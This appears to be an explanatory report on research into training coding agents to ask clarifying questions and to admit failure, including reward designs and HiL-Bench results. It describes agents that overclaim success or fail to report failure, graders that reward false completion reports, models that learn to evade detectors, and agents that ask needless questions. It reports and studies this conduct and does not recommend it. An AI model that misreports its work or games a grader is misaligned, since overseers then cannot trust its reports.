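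The researchers compared the six kinds of information using Shapley values, a method from game theory that estimates how much each factor contributes to a result across different combinations of factors. Information about the error itself, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, mattered most, followed by details of how to write the fix and then software versions. A description of the correct behaviour mattered less. The margins of error overlapped, so the order is only a rough guide.

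The researchers argue that the details people omit most often are not the ones agents most need, but their figures are inconsistent. In the paper's text, expected behaviour is the detail most often missing from reports (65%), but the table gives that figure for error information. If the table is right, people often omit what agents most need.

They also studied which questions a user could answer, counting a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions were usually about things the user could see or do, such as sharing an error message, running a command or giving a version number. A typical unanswerable question was "What is the middleware execution order?", which concerns the program's inner workings. As models asked more questions, the share that users could answer fell and the agent's success rate levelled off.

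The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B, a small model, to write the questions. They gave it 3,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning on another 1,000 tasks. Running a coding agent to test every set of questions would have been too expensive, so they scored the questions on four qualities instead:

1. **New:** the report doesn't already contain the answer.
2. **Specific:** the question isn't a template that would fit any bug.
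3. **Answerable:** the full report contains the answer.
4. **Relevant:** the question concerns a kind of information that affected success in the 700 tasks.

A set of questions that failed one check got no credit for the later ones. Otherwise, the model could have scored well on answerability by asking for information already in the report. The table shows how a separate coding agent did on 250 tasks with questions from different sources.

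| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, no reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, no reward for relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, all four rewards | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed (full report) | 41.6% | – |

The trained model solved about as many tasks as GPT-5 (three more out of 250) and asked 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% were about error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

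The user could still answer only about 37% of its questions, the same share as GPT-5's. Success fell to 24.4% without the answerability reward, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues take this as evidence that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. But the share of answerable questions in that version fell only to 34%, and the version trained only on examples solved just 24.2% of tasks even though 38% of its questions were answerable. Something else must have contributed to the drop, perhaps chance differences between training runs.

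The method covers only questions asked before the work starts, and every report used in testing had something missing. The researchers also found that their model was worse than GPT-5 at spotting gaps when doing so required a deep understanding of the code.

### Teaching a model when not to ask

To learn when to stay quiet, a model needs training tasks that require no question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, included such tasks in a method called CIGAsk, which they tested on questions about financial tables and other texts instead of code. One part of the reward depends on whether the model should have asked at all:

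| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The other part measures how useful the user's reply was. A separate, unchanging copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is 0.3 times the logarithm of the ratio. If the reply raises that probability from 20% to 60%, the reward is about 0.33. A vague question gets no reward if the reply leaves the probability unchanged.

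Prompting alone worked badly with the underlying 7-billion-parameter model. When the model could choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones. After training, it asked on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones.

That is a large improvement, but only about 16% of the requests in the financial data were ambiguous. At that rate, the trained model would question 140 ambiguous requests and 218 clear ones in every 1,000, so roughly six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. Penalizing needless questions during training therefore doesn't guarantee high precision in use, especially if most requests are complete.

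Training can also teach a model to ask too few questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a November 2026 study of ambiguous references in conversation, included tasks that required two or three questions. In one reinforcement-learning run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end of the run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the tasks that needed more. This didn't happen in other runs of the same method.

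The users in these experiments are mostly simulated, so a needless question only loses the agent the points the researchers choose to deduct. *Asking What Matters* penalized the share of questions that were poor, not the number asked. A fixed penalty of 0.1 points also can't represent a developer who is managing several agents and gives less attention to each new prompt. Companies could vary the penalty during training and tell the model how large it is, much as Kalai and colleagues suggest for wrong answers, so that an agent learns to ask less when its developer is busy.

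A model may also learn to recognise which training tasks reward questions. If every task with an ask_human() tool is missing information, the model can learn to ask whenever it sees the tool. It might then ask too much when it has the tool and too little when it has to write its question in ordinary text. Mixing complete and incomplete tasks, and varying the tools and instructions in both, should weaken that habit.

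### Honesty that varies by chance

Training agents to admit failure is a different problem, because rewarding correct work may have no consistent effect on whether they admit it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used examples to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, to admit when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it with rewards for correct solutions only, and repeated this second stage 20 times with different random settings.

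The 20 resulting models solved similar shares of the puzzles, between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten admitted failure more often than the model had before this stage and ten less often, so the reward didn't consistently make them more or less honest.

Tiny differences changed how often the models admitted failure. When the researchers altered only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. In another test, they made ten copies of one half-trained model and finished training each with different random choices. The copies admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

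To test whether this happened only with admissions, the researchers also taught the model to say "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined when to say it, the phrase appeared in between 0 and 90% of replies, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined it, 19 of the 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A behaviour can apparently drift a long way during training unless a clear rule governs it.

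Feng and colleagues made admissions more consistent by penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour on puzzles it failed. With this penalty, the smallest models solved fewer puzzles, although a 7-billion-parameter model solved a few more. Telling the model that its answer was wrong did not make its admissions more consistent, so a model can have evidence of its failure and still not report it. Starting the admission for the model had a larger effect.

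The experiments used short puzzles and mostly small models. A 32-billion-parameter model that the researchers simply told to report failures also varied widely between training runs in how reliably it did so, but its ability to solve the puzzles varied widely too. If something similar happens in larger coding agents, a company has to measure honesty separately for each new version, because a version that passes as many tests as the last one may not report failure as reliably.

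### When training rewards a good report

An agent's final message can also affect its reward if a person or model grades the work partly by reading it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that such graders may prefer a report that claims the work is complete to one that admits it is only partly done, in which case training would penalize honest reports. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for misleading reports but doesn't test it. It also points out that if training tasks are so easy that models always do the work they report, the models don't learn from training the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it.

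Whether an agent scores better by admitting failure depends on how often the grader catches false claims and how heavily it penalizes them. Suppose an honest report of half-finished work earns 0.5 points, and a false claim of success earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. False claims earn more on average unless the grader catches at least half of them. If each caught claim also loses 3 points, the grader needs to catch only one in eight to remove that advantage.

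Graders who check reports against the record of the work could meet either standard. FaithDetector caught 87% of unfaithful claims in its test. But a model trained against a detector might learn to make false claims that the detector misses, so a company would need to keep some checks out of training. Another option is to reward the model for reporting problems through a separate channel. Other researchers explored this in 2025, according to Feng and colleagues.

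### Training and the rise in scores

Training of this kind could explain part of the steep rise in HiL-Bench scores during 2026. Scale AI published its reward formula in April and has made 100 tasks public in each domain, slightly fewer than the 120 per domain it used to train Qwen3 32B. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They call the ranking vague because it gives no measure of how much worse a wrong answer is.

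But the training experiments described here used models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and none included the models that led the leaderboard in December. They show that a company could raise its scores by rewarding good questions, but not how much of the rise came from such rewards. Better general ability, longer runs and changes to the test settings may each have contributed. To separate these causes, a company would have to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with rewards for asking and one without, under the same test conditions.
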